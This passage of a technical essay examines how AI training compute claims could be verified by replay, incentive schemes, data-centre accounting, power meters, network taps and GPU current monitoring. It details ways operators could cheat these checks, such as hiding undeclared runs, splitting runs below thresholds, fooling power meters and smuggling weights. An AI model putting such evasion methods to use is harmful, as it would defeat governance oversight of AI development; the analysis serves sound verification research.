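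Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking has a cost and verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no system of payments can make honesty the best choice for both sides. Rewarding verifiers for each instance of cheating they find works only if cheating is common enough. Replaying 300 segments of the reference run costs $4.2 million, so if one run in a thousand were false, the reward for catching it would have to exceed $4 billion to cover the verifier's costs.

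The solution is to give verifiers something to find in honest runs. The protocol defines a normal random seed and two alternatives for each stage. The prover secretly selects some stages, called flags, uses an alternative seed in each, and commits to the list. In the experiments, 20% of stages were flags. A flagged stage is still valid training, so the work is not wasted.

The verifier first replays a stage with the normal seed. If the result doesn't match, it tries one of the alternatives and reports which type of flag it found. The prover then reveals its list, and the verifier receives a payment for each flag. Because there are two types, the verifier can't simply report every mismatch as a flag without checking further. If a prover disguises a false stage as a flag, a verifier that checks that stage has a 50% chance of catching the prover.

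At a flag rate of 20%, the method works only if the payment for each flag is at least 11 times the cost of training a stage. When five verifiers each checked 50 of the 1,000 stages, each spent about 6% of the training time, and all five together spent roughly 31%. The method assumes that provers and verifiers don't collude. A prover could defeat it by sharing the secret list with a verifier and splitting the payments.

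A government inspectorate with salaried staff would not depend on such rewards, but it could still face a version of the dilemma if it paid a contractor for each segment replayed.

### When the prover is a state

A blockchain can require a deposit before training starts and keep it if the prover fails a check. Su and colleagues calculate how large the penalty has to be:

penalty > (saving + (1 − p) × private gain) ÷ (p − f) − payment

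Here p is the chance of detection, f is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest prover, and the private gain is whatever else the cheater gets if it isn't caught. A contractor that skips 1% of the reference run to save $1.4 million may have no private gain. With a 95% chance of detection, losing the payment is more than enough to deter that contractor.

A state's private gain from cheating could be far larger than the cost of the run. Under a treaty, it might fake 1% of a permitted run to hide that its chips used 10^24 FLOP for something else. It might even use extra compute to make the false segments convincing, since it would not be trying to save electricity. There would probably be no deposit to seize, so the penalty would depend on how other governments responded.

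The formula also multiplies the private gain by 1 − p, because a blockchain can reject a false result and leave the cheater with nothing. But a state that secretly trains a military model still has the model after inspectors discover the training. If the model is worth $10 billion to that state, the expected penalty has to exceed $10 billion even if detection is certain.

Shavit assumes a more cautious opponent, a state that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A high chance of detection deters such a state, and more checks raise that chance. If 1% of a run's segments are false, raising the chance from 95% to 99.9% takes 688 checks instead of 299. With 100-step segments, 688 checks re-execute about 7% of the reference run. If inspectors choose and replay segments every day, they may also find a false one before the secret model is finished.

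## Does a successful replay show that the claimed compute was spent?

A successful replay shows that the saved results in the prover's record follow from the code, data and starting weights, but not how much computation the prover used to get them. The verifier can count its own operations during the replay, but it can conclude that the prover did as many only if there was no way to produce the record with fewer. Even then, the replay can't verify a claim that the prover used at most a certain amount of compute, because the prover may have done other work that the record leaves out.

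These problems remain even if the verifier replays all one million steps of the reference run and every checkpoint matches bit for bit.

### The verifier's work and the prover's work

A replay can succeed even if the prover used much less compute than claimed. Suppose a prover claims to have added the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, saving the running total after every thousand. The verifier repeats all the additions and finds that every saved total is correct. But the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the prover could have calculated each saved total in three operations, or 3,000 operations in all.

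The verifier has learned that about a million additions are enough to produce the record. This is an upper limit on the work required, but an at-least claim needs a lower limit:

prover's work ≥ cheapest way to produce the record ≤ verifier's work

The replay supports the claim only if the cheapest way takes about as much work as the replay.

Baker and colleagues call a record faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could feasibly produce the record without doing that work. A replay tests only whether the record is faithful. Jia and colleagues made uniqueness a formal requirement of Proof-of-Learning: on average, forging a record must take at least as much effort as training. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) likewise considers only forgeries that take less effort than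 honest training, because a forger who needs more effort would do better to train the model.

Proofs of work have a milder version of the same problem. *On The Cost Distribution of a Memory Bound Function*, which analyzes a puzzle meant to deter spam, points out that a solution doesn't reveal how many steps the prover took. The solution shows only that the prover completed a task that takes a known number of steps on average under the prescribed procedure.

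Ordinary training lacks all four properties that make hash puzzles good evidence of work:

| Property of a hash puzzle | Ordinary training, checked by replay |
|---|---|
| It has no known shortcut | Some code and data allow shortcuts, and nobody has proved a minimum for the rest |
| The prover can't start early | The prover may have done the run years ago |
| A solution works for only one prover | Anyone with a copy of the transcript can present it |
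| Checking takes far less work than solving | A full replay takes as much work as the run, and a 3% spot check takes about a thirty-third |

### Cheaper ways to get the same weights

The simplest way to inflate a claim is to declare work that has no effect. A prover could submit code that trains the reference model, runs a second model of the same size alongside it, and multiplies the second model's output by zero. The verifier runs the code as written and performs 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The prover removed the second model before training, so it performed only 10^26 FLOP and got the same weights.

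Baker and colleagues list this as one of several ways to inflate compute use. They think it is harder to counter than the others they consider, such as submitting the same work twice. They suggest using a compiler and an AI model to look for unused computations, and checking whether the trained model performs as well as expected for the compute claimed.

The declared code might not train the model at all. It could read each new set of weights from a file disguised as training data and copy it over the old weights. A replay of this code would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues propose requiring the code to have the structure of real training:

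new weights = old weights + update rule(gradients so far)

The verifier could check the gradients by running its own backward pass in place of the prover's, and could require the update rule to be a short program. Any hidden tricks would then have to be in the forward pass or the loss calculation, which the verifier could inspect more closely.

Honest code can allow shortcuts too. Many networks turn negative intermediate results into zeros, and a program that skips multiplications by zero gets the same totals. If 80% of a layer's inputs are zero, the prover could in principle skip 80% of that layer's multiplications, although GPUs are poor at skipping zeros scattered at random. Ordinary training has no protection against this, but the scheme that Komargodski and Weinstein helped design adds fresh noise to the matrices, so that even matrices of zeros should take as much work to multiply as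 any others.

Faster multiplication algorithms are less of a threat to an exact replay. Strassen's method, published in 1969, divides each matrix into quarters and needs seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. With floating-point numbers, it rounds differently from the ordinary method, so a bitwise comparison would normally expose it. With whole numbers, it gives the same answer, so a prover training in integers could use it to skip an eighth of the multiplications. Applying it again to the seven smaller multiplications raises the saving to about 23%, and further rounds save more. But each round also requires more additions and produces larger intermediate numbers, which might cancel out the saving.

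An exact replay would also normally expose a prover that declared 16-bit arithmetic but used 8-bit, while a replay with a loose tolerance might miss it. But even an exact replay doesn't show how fast the prover's chips ran. The reference run takes 69 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization and 56 million at 50%, and the record is the same in both cases. So a replay is better evidence for a claim in FLOP than for one in GPU-hours.

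The prover can also reuse work. If two customers order the same training, the prover could do it once and give both the same transcript. Both replays would succeed, but the prover would have done half the work it billed for. Jia and colleagues describe a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and claims its starting weights were a lucky random choice. Proof-of-Learning checks the starting weights to catch this.

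If the verifier approves the code and chooses the random seed, most of these tricks stop working. No known general method reaches exactly the same weights as an ordinary large training run with far less arithmetic. An exact replay then reasonably supports the claim that at least the stated compute was spent. But this assumes that no such method exists, and researchers have tested that assumption much less than the one behind SHA-256.

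### Old transcripts and fresh seeds

Commitments sent during the claimed training period don't show when the work happened. A prover that finished the reference run last year could send the verifier its thousand checkpoint hashes this year, one every 83 minutes. Every replay would succeed, while the 50,000 GPUs supposedly doing the run would be free for other work for 58 days.

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, explain the general problem: a timestamp shows when somebody published a result, not when they began computing it. To rule out earlier work, the computation must depend on a value that nobody could have predicted. In training, the verifier could announce a random value just before the run, and the prover would use it to calculate the seed:

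seed = hash(verifier's value, prover's name, code, dataset)

This seed would determine the starting weights and the order of the data, much as the latest block does in SEDULity. A prover could not have started the run before the announcement, and a second prover would need a different seed.

The value could come from a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes a beacon's main guarantees: outsiders can't predict the numbers, and the operator didn't generate them long in advance. A dishonest operator could break both guarantees by giving the prover next month's numbers. A verifier that generates its own values avoids this risk.

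If the verifier sends only one value, at the start, a prover with extra chips can still work ahead. It could finish the run in 29 days, release the hashes over 58 days, and use the chips for something else in the remaining time. Baker and colleagues suggest making later results depend on values from the verifier and having the prover share intermediate results more often. For example, the verifier could send a new value each morning to set the order of that day's data, and the prover could return a hash of the weights each evening.

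The reference run completes 17,280 steps a day, which take 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If those steps can't be done with less computation, a prover that completes them between the morning value and the evening hash must have had hardware capable of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the equivalent of at least 20,000 of the reference run's GPUs at peak speed. The verifier would then have evidence of the cluster's size as well as the amount of work.

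This estimate depends on an assumption about the fastest chips available to the prover. If its chips were twice as fast, 10,000 would be enough. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova need a similar assumption for verifiable delay functions, which are calculations that take a fixed number of sequential steps but are quick to check. On an Apple M4 computer, a million steps took 7.0 seconds and the check took 0.012 seconds. The number of steps implies a minimum time only if there is a limit on how fast anyone's machine can do them. A valid answer also doesn't show who computed it, since the prover could have passed the task to somebody else, just as a training company could rent another company's data center.

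### What fresh values cost a developer

The hashes and seeds take little computation, but the developer loses some control over the data order. Developers sometimes save their best text for the end of training, which a complete shuffle would prevent. They could keep most of this control by dividing the text into daily portions of about 290 billion tokens and fixing the order of the portions in advance. Each day's value would then be used to shuffle only the text within that day's portion.

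If all 50,000 GPUs stopped for one minute a day to wait for the values, the reference run would lose about 48,000 GPU-hours, worth $97,000 at $2 each. This is less than 0.1% of the run's cost, and the developer could avoid most of this loss by applying each value a few steps after it arrives.

Interruptions would be harder to handle. When training goes badly, engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that seemed to cause the problem. They would have to report the change and get a new value, or the next replay would fail. The verifier would also learn when the run began, how fast it progressed and when it had problems, which the developer might prefer to keep private.

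In reinforcement learning, nobody can fix the data order in advance, so the verifier's value could instead set the random choices the model makes while writing its answers. This would show that the prover generated the answers after receiving the value, but a replay would then have to reproduce those choices too.

### The undeclared run

Suppose a treaty limits a company with 100,000 GPUs to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Half of the GPUs do the reference run, with approved code and fresh values every day. The other half train a second model on different data for the same 58 days. The company declares only the first run.

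The verifier replays every step of the declared run, and every bit matches. The company has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third more than the treaty allows. The two runs share no weights or data, so nothing in the first transcript depends on the second. More checks wouldn't help. The share of false segments in the declared transcript is zero, so the chance of finding one is

1 − (1 − 0)^k = 0

for any number of checks k. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* acknowledges this limit when it encourages companies to publish hashes of their training transcripts, noting that this would not prove they had trained no other models.

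A second run can use the same chips as the first. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested an operator that switches a GPU between declared inference and prohibited training. A sensor around the power cable detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the method first needs a recording of the current during declared work. If the operator secretly trained during that recording, the sensor could miss later training without giving any warning.

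Because these measurements do not depend on the prover's list of runs, they can reveal work that a replay can't. Cankaya and colleagues also look outside the training record, by hashing all the data that enters and leaves a data center. They aim to stop the prover from secretly removing the results of an undeclared run, though the run itself could still take place.

A prover can also hide a large run by splitting it into smaller ones. The prover could present the reference run as 11 runs of about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, each just below the EU threshold of 10^25. If each run starts from the previous one's final weights, all 11 replays will succeed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known procedure. This would expose the split but rule out ordinary fine-tuning unless the rules made an exception. Proof-of-Learning requires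 a record for any earlier model, which would allow fine-tuning as long as somebody still has all those records.

### Different totals for the same transcript

Even when nobody means to hide anything, the compute total can include work that isn't in the transcript. In every row of the table, the same reference run is replayed flawlessly. The last column applies the European Commission's guidelines.

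| Other work by the prover | Total FLOP, including the declared run | Does the other work count toward this model in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^26 | Not applicable |
| Generating ten trillion private synthetic tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Training an earlier model, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to provide the starting weights | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Training a separate model of equal size | 2.0 × 10^26 | No, it has its own total |
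| Two more full runs, both discarded | 3.0 × 10^26 | No, if they were failed experiments |

Discarded runs are especially hard to find because the final model may contain no trace of them. Choi and colleagues designed their data-verification method to let developers experiment. The prover adds a 32-bit number of its choice when generating the seed, which gives it about 4.3 billion possible seeds for each dataset. A verifier that receives one transcript can't tell how many other seeds the prover tried. If provers were required to request a value from the verifier for every run, the verifier could count the requests, but a prover could still do a secret run without requesting one.

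When a model trains on synthetic data, replaying the training shows which text was used but not how much computation went into generating it, because that happened before the training began. In the example in the table, the developer generates ten trillion tokens and trains on the best one trillion. Even if the verifier confirms that a model of the same size wrote all the text used in training, this accounts for only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The other 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP went into generating the nine trillion tokens left out of the training data.

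Baker and colleagues suggest asking developers where a sample of their data came from. A developer could point to a position in a public dataset, name an outside supplier or provide the program that generated the text. This could reveal undeclared synthetic data, but a verifier would still need the developer's own records or measurements of its chips to learn how much data it discarded.

A model built on an earlier one raises a similar problem. The verifier can see that the starting weights aren't random, but it can't tell from them how much compute was used to train the earlier model. It needs the earlier transcript for that, which may belong to another company or no longer exist.

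### Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's work on training data

By 2023, researchers had shown how to forge Proof-of-Learning records by choosing convenient starting weights or constructing data that moved the weights in a desired direction. In response, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set a stricter goal than stopping forgeries that used little compute. They wanted to verify which data had produced a model, even if the prover was willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run.

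Forgery matters for claims that a run used at most a given amount of compute. A prover that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to forge a record of a 10^26 FLOP run has still used at least the 10^26 it claimed. But if the forgery hides extra training, the prover may have exceeded a compute limit.

Their fixed seeds and data order make it hard to invent a second valid history for the same model. They also looked for false histories by using the model's temporary memory of recent text. In one experiment, they switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint and presented the result as a single run. Almost every segment was genuine, so a few random replays would probably have missed the switch. But the weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the text from before it.

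In another experiment, they disguised such a jump by blending the weights from an early checkpoint with those from the end of a run, in small steps. The loss improved smoothly, as it would in real training. The memory test still exposed the false checkpoints using only 1% of the text, because the model had not learned the text recorded for each segment.

The test therefore improves on a spot check by examining every segment, if only lightly, and by helping the verifier decide which ones to replay. If a prover adds undeclared text, the size of the weight changes can also point to the affected segments. But Choi and colleagues warn that a prover could hide this sign by also skipping some declared text, or by using a lower learning rate than it reports. They found that the memory effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*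 notes that Choi and colleagues tested attacks only one at a time.

Together with replays, these tests can support a claim that the prover used no more than a given amount of text in one declared run, but not a similar claim about everything the company trained, because a separate model would leave no trace in the checkpoints being tested.

### When an at-least claim is enough

Many people who pay for training don't need to know what else the contractor's chips did. In the arrangement Su and colleagues consider, the customer specifies the starting model, data, training method and number of steps before the work begins, so the contractor can't add useless operations to the code or choose a convenient starting point. If the contractor finds a faster way to produce the same weights, the customer still gets the model it ordered. The faster method matters to the customer only if the contract sets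 the price by FLOP or GPU-hours.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers who pay to fine-tune a company's private model. During training, the company commits to the values that pass between blocks of layers. Afterward, the customer chooses which layers and steps to check, and recomputing them shows whether the company calculated them correctly. The customer can learn a lot about whether the company skipped training, but nothing about the company's other projects.

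At-least claims also help operators show that their chips were busy with permitted work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives the example of a cloud provider that wants to show which models its customers trained, as evidence that nobody used its chips for a large unreported run. The owner of a cluster that runs climate simulations might want to offer similar evidence about its own work. A replay with fresh values and frequent commitments could be strong evidence that these operators' chips did a given amount of work in a given period.

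But an operator that wants to hide a run now has a reason to exaggerate its permitted work. If it can produce a record of 10^26 FLOP with half that computation, it has 5 × 10^25 FLOP left for a secret run, which is five times the EU threshold. The verifier would therefore have to look for useless operations, reused transcripts and other shortcuts even in permitted work.

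## Can accounting for all of a data centre's capacity rule out undeclared training?

Accounting for a data center's capacity can rule out a large undeclared training run, provided the run would need more compute than the accounts leave unexplained. Compute accounting starts with everything the site's chips could have done and subtracts the work that the verifier has confirmed:

undeclared compute ≤ capacity − verified use

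Subtracting the minimum verified use from a site's total capacity gives the maximum compute left for other work. Suppose a site's chips could deliver 100 units of compute in a month, and the verifier confirms that permitted work used at least 94. The operator then had at most six units left for anything else. If the verifier underestimates the capacity or overestimates the permitted work, the operator has compute for hidden work that the accounts don't show.

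### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover did the declared work as described | Replay randomly chosen segments |
| 1.B | The declared work follows the rules | Test the models and data |
| 2.A | Known data centers did no other large-scale work | Compute accounting |
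| 2.B | There are no undeclared clusters of chips | Track chips from the factory |

Replay belongs to subgoal 1.A. It also gives the verifier the amount of verified use to subtract from the chips' capacity in 2.A, but the verifier needs other methods to determine that capacity.

A cheater has to defeat only one subgoal and will probably choose the easiest, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Flawless replays add little protection if nobody checks the chips the operator reports as idle. A prover could also combine two small violations, one at a known site and one at a hidden site. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit for each subgoal, such as half the overall limit.

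### A 6% error

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among different uses. The aim is to let outsiders check whether a company has kept a promise to slow its work on more capable AI. Each company would do the following:

1. It logs every workload in GPU-hours, with details such as the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the model or data used.
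2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. It sorts the workloads by whether they help to make AI more capable, and estimates how much compute was idle.
4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

In their example, 64% of the compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities, and 19% goes to serving customers. Another 7% is idle because the chips are spares, out of service or not yet in use. The rest goes to safeguards, other research, and customer traffic that the company later trains on.

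Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This is a forecast for a proposed audit with measures beyond the basic logs and reports, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. Two of the loopholes that worry them most, neither of which requires an outright lie, are compute outside the company's own accounts and capabilities research that the company labels as something else.

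The same percentage gives an idea of how much training could escape the accounts. At 40% utilization, the reference run's 50,000 GPUs do this much work in a year:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP

If 6% remains unexplained, that is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

| Unexplained share | Equivalent number of GPUs, all year | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
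| 1% | 500 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 1.6% | 800 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 6% | 3,000 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 16% | 8,000 | 1 × 10^26 |

With a 6% error, the verifier could rule out a second run as large as the reference run, but not several runs just above the EU threshold. To rule out even one of those, it would have to account for more than 98% of the year's compute. At the same error, a site with ten times as many GPUs would leave ten times as much compute unaccounted for, enough for almost four reference runs. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same amount of compute, so Baker and colleagues expect monitoring from outside the chips to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

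*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. That is plausible for a rough total. Keeping the error to a few percent will be much harder, because even an honest operator may not know exactly how much computation its chips could have done.

### Idle time and uncertain utilization

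An AI chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. One option that Baker and colleagues describe is to count the hours when the chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken:

GPU-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

The reference run used 69 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator would reach 50%, the run accounts for only 56 million of those hours, and an honest prover seems to be hiding a fifth of its activity. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the verifier assumes 40% but the prover has secretly reached 50%, the prover can finish the declared run early and use the remaining 14 million GPU-hours for something else. At 50% utilization, those hours provide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

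A verifier that wants to avoid being fooled will therefore assume high utilization, but this makes it more likely to accuse honest provers. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the highest utilization that similar clusters have achieved, and helping less efficient operators reach that level.

The verifier could also estimate how many operations the chips performed, using measurements such as power draw, and compare the estimate with the declared number. Activation recomputation makes this difficult. If the verifier lets a training run use 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6 to allow for recomputation, a prover that doesn't recompute anything has a third of the declared compute to spare. For the reference run, that is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement could ban recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient.

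Idle time is easier to measure, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a working one. Baker and colleagues propose putting meters on the servers' power supplies, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to stop the operator from bypassing them. Idle time is still worth measuring carefully, because falsely reporting 7% of the reference cluster as idle, the share in Dean and Larsen's example, could hide 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

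### The limits of a power meter

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable ought to reveal how many operations a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how far this works if the operator is trying to deceive the meter. They divide the energy into three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead

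The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but has only a range for the energy each operation takes and for the overhead, which is the power the chip draws without doing any declared work. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying, and the overhead was 60 to 101 watts.

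An honest prover might have used energy at the top of both ranges, so the verifier has to accept a reading that high. A dishonest prover at the bottom of both ranges could use the difference for hidden work. The lowest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured was 0.51 picojoules, but this was for 8-bit multiplications by zero, which have no practical use.

In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case may be unachievable, since it assumes every quantity simultaneously takes the value most favorable to hiding work. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

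Replay helps here even without comparing weights, because the verifier can run the declared work on its own hardware and measure how much energy it takes. This removes most of the uncertainty about the declared operations. The table applies Kimpson and colleagues' results for individual A100s to the reference run's GPUs, which could do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed in 58 days. This is only an illustration, because they leave the extension to a whole data centre as an open problem.

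| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of capacity | On the reference cluster in 58 days |
|---|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Also how much energy the declared work takes, from a replay | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Also that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a real language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
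| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The limit drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because a chip uses more energy per operation at higher speeds and voltages. Without that information, the limit stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method of checking the clock speed. They also assume that the energy per operation differs by only about 0.05 picojoules between the prover's hardware and the verifier's. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% or 3%, but a different type of chip could differ by much more.

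The lowest figure, 0.059, is a share of peak capacity, so it isn't directly comparable to Dean and Larsen's 6%, which is a share of the work actually done. Over a year it would come to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP on the reference cluster, more than twice the amount calculated above. About 70% of this limit comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If the verifier could trust a direct measurement of the overhead, the limit would fall to about 0.03.

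### Occupying the spare capacity

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case, the declared work uses 42% of peak capacity, close to the reference run's 40%. If the declared work used 100%, no capacity would be left for hidden work, regardless of the meter reading.

A verifier could account for closer to 100% of a site's capacity by giving its idle chips puzzles. It would send each idle GPU a fresh random value, which the GPU would use to generate and multiply large matrices. The answer would be due just after the fastest possible finishing time, and the verifier would recompute a sample of the answers. Like any proof of work, these puzzles establish only a minimum amount of computation, but a minimum is enough to subtract from the site's total capacity. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes using proof of work or proof of memory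 to account for more than 95% of computation.

Keeping 7% of the reference cluster busy in this way would occupy 3,500 GPUs. At an assumed 700 watts each and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2 million a year. The brief gaps within a training run are harder to fill, because puzzles there would compete with the training for memory and probably slow it down.

To use the puzzles, the verifier also needs to know how fast the chips are. If a GPU can finish a puzzle in 50 seconds but the verifier thinks it takes 60, the GPU is free for a sixth of the time. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes short speed tests for a network of computers whose owners sell their capacity. Every five minutes, each machine multiplies 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and returns a hash of the result before a deadline. Once a day, it also trains a small transformer for ten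 steps. The organizers create each test less than a second before sending it, so nobody can compute the answer in advance. Together, the tests use at most 0.5% of a machine's capacity.

These tests catch a seller that exaggerates its speed. A prover under a compute limit has an incentive to understate its speed and could answer slowly on purpose, so the verifier needs its own estimate of the chip's top speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known models, or taking a sample apart and scanning its circuits, in case the manufacturer is helping the prover.

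A memory challenge occupies a GPU's memory instead of its processors. The verifier sends a seed, and the GPU uses it to fill its spare memory with data that takes a long time to generate. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. A GPU that kept the data can return them at once, but one that used the space for something else must generate them again and will answer too late.

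The challenge would have to cover almost all of the memory. If each of the reference cluster's GPUs had 80 gigabytes, the cluster would have 4 petabytes. The reference run's training state takes up 12 terabytes, or 0.3% of that, so a challenge that accounted for 99% of the memory would leave room for three copies of it. A memory challenge also doesn't limit what the operator does with an approved model already in memory.

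### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of little use if its results never leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose network taps, devices that read the data passing through a cable, on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover submits the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded output.

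The weights alone of the reference run's model take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The prover could send them out over an untapped 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. With the taps in place, it would have to disguise them as permitted traffic or smuggle them out on a physical device.

Much of the design aims to prevent data from being hidden in network traffic. Network packets contain fields that the sender can fill with almost any number, and the delays between packets can also carry a message. The proposed gateway replaces the contents of these fields with random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together, and evens out the timing. Optical splitters give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

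Even with the taps, a secret model could stay in the data centre and answer questions, and its answers, at a few pages of text, would be much easier to smuggle out than 2 terabytes of weights. Taps between the chips inside the data centre would reveal more, because training requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data. But manufacturers often build those connections into the same package as the chip, so according to Baker and colleagues, tapping all of them would require redesigning some hardware.

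*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes security processors that would replace the subtraction with a direct count. When a chip passes on an intermediate result, the processor next to it would attach a receipt for the computation that produced the result. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the total compute used to train a finished model, without any assumption about utilization. The count would cover only chips that have the processors.

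In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya questions whether compute totals are enough in any case. The working paper's examples of possible rules include approving every model before use and banning certain uses. Neither a model's total FLOP nor a site's split between training and inference shows whether an operator has followed such rules. Cankaya would instead collect evidence that identifies every pass through a model, mainly with network taps, and add memory challenges and regular memory wipes to make hidden work harder. The whole system is meant to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

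### Listening to the supply current

The current a GPU draws fluctuates as the chip switches between kinds of operation, and the pattern may show what kind of work it is doing. Earlier studies built classifiers to recognize training from these patterns or from the chip's own sensors, with accuracies of 97% and 98%. Their accuracy fell sharply on some disguised training that was not among the examples used to build them.

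*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, describes a method that needs no such examples. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detection program learned only what the declared work looked like, which was either running a language model or sitting idle. It flagged any five-second stretch that looked different, and raised an alarm if it flagged at least three of five consecutive stretches.

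The program that detected all 188 hidden episodes with one false alarm in 8.8 hours also flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise.

These are good results for one GPU, but at that rate 50,000 separate monitors would raise about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because the GPU was in use for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The tests used a small model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work never included training. The tests therefore don't show whether the method could find a secret training run at a site that is also allowed to train.

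The reference recording is the main weakness. If the inspectors forget to record one type of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms during that work, so the inspectors can see that something is wrong. Secret training during the recording is worse, because even a small amount can make the monitor miss later training without any sign of a problem. In one test, training made up only about 5% of the part of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, yet the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

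Inspectors could check the monitor by asking the operator to run some training openly. The monitor would have passed such a check, because it flagged more than 99% of ordinary training in that same test. Kimpson recommends test runs that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might, and recordings made under supervision on several different days. With a recording from only one day, the program flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

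Even a perfect monitor of this kind would show only which GPU-hours matched the declared work, not how many FLOP were used. The verifier could leave the other GPU-hours recorded as unexplained.

### Starting with inference

Several groups would verify inference first and training later. Amodo, which builds tools for this kind of verification, lists example claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and the first is that certain chips do only inference. A comment on the LessWrong forum version of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, also recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

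There are good technical reasons for this order. Inference uses fixed weights, which stop rounding differences from building up. Baker and colleagues list six causes of varying results and point to fairly simple remedies for all of them, such as recording the random seeds, replaying whole batches or using whole-number arithmetic. Inference also doesn't normally recompute activations, which removes one of the uncertainties in the accounts.

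Inference also needs much less communication than training. A full set of gradients for the reference run's model takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per number, and the run produces a new set every five seconds, or 400 gigabytes per second. A site that served a million tokens per second would send out about 200 megabytes per second, even with the 200 bytes of packaging that Cankaya and colleagues say often accompany each token. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between groups of chips especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth for text. Such limits would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. However, developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

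Accounting for all of a data centre's capacity can still miss undeclared training, because inference is now a large part of training. Generating answers takes a quarter or more of the compute in reinforcement learning, and generating the synthetic data in the earlier example took 2 × 10^25 FLOP of inference, twice the EU threshold. An operator could truthfully show that a site ran only inference, even if that inference produced training data for a model elsewhere.

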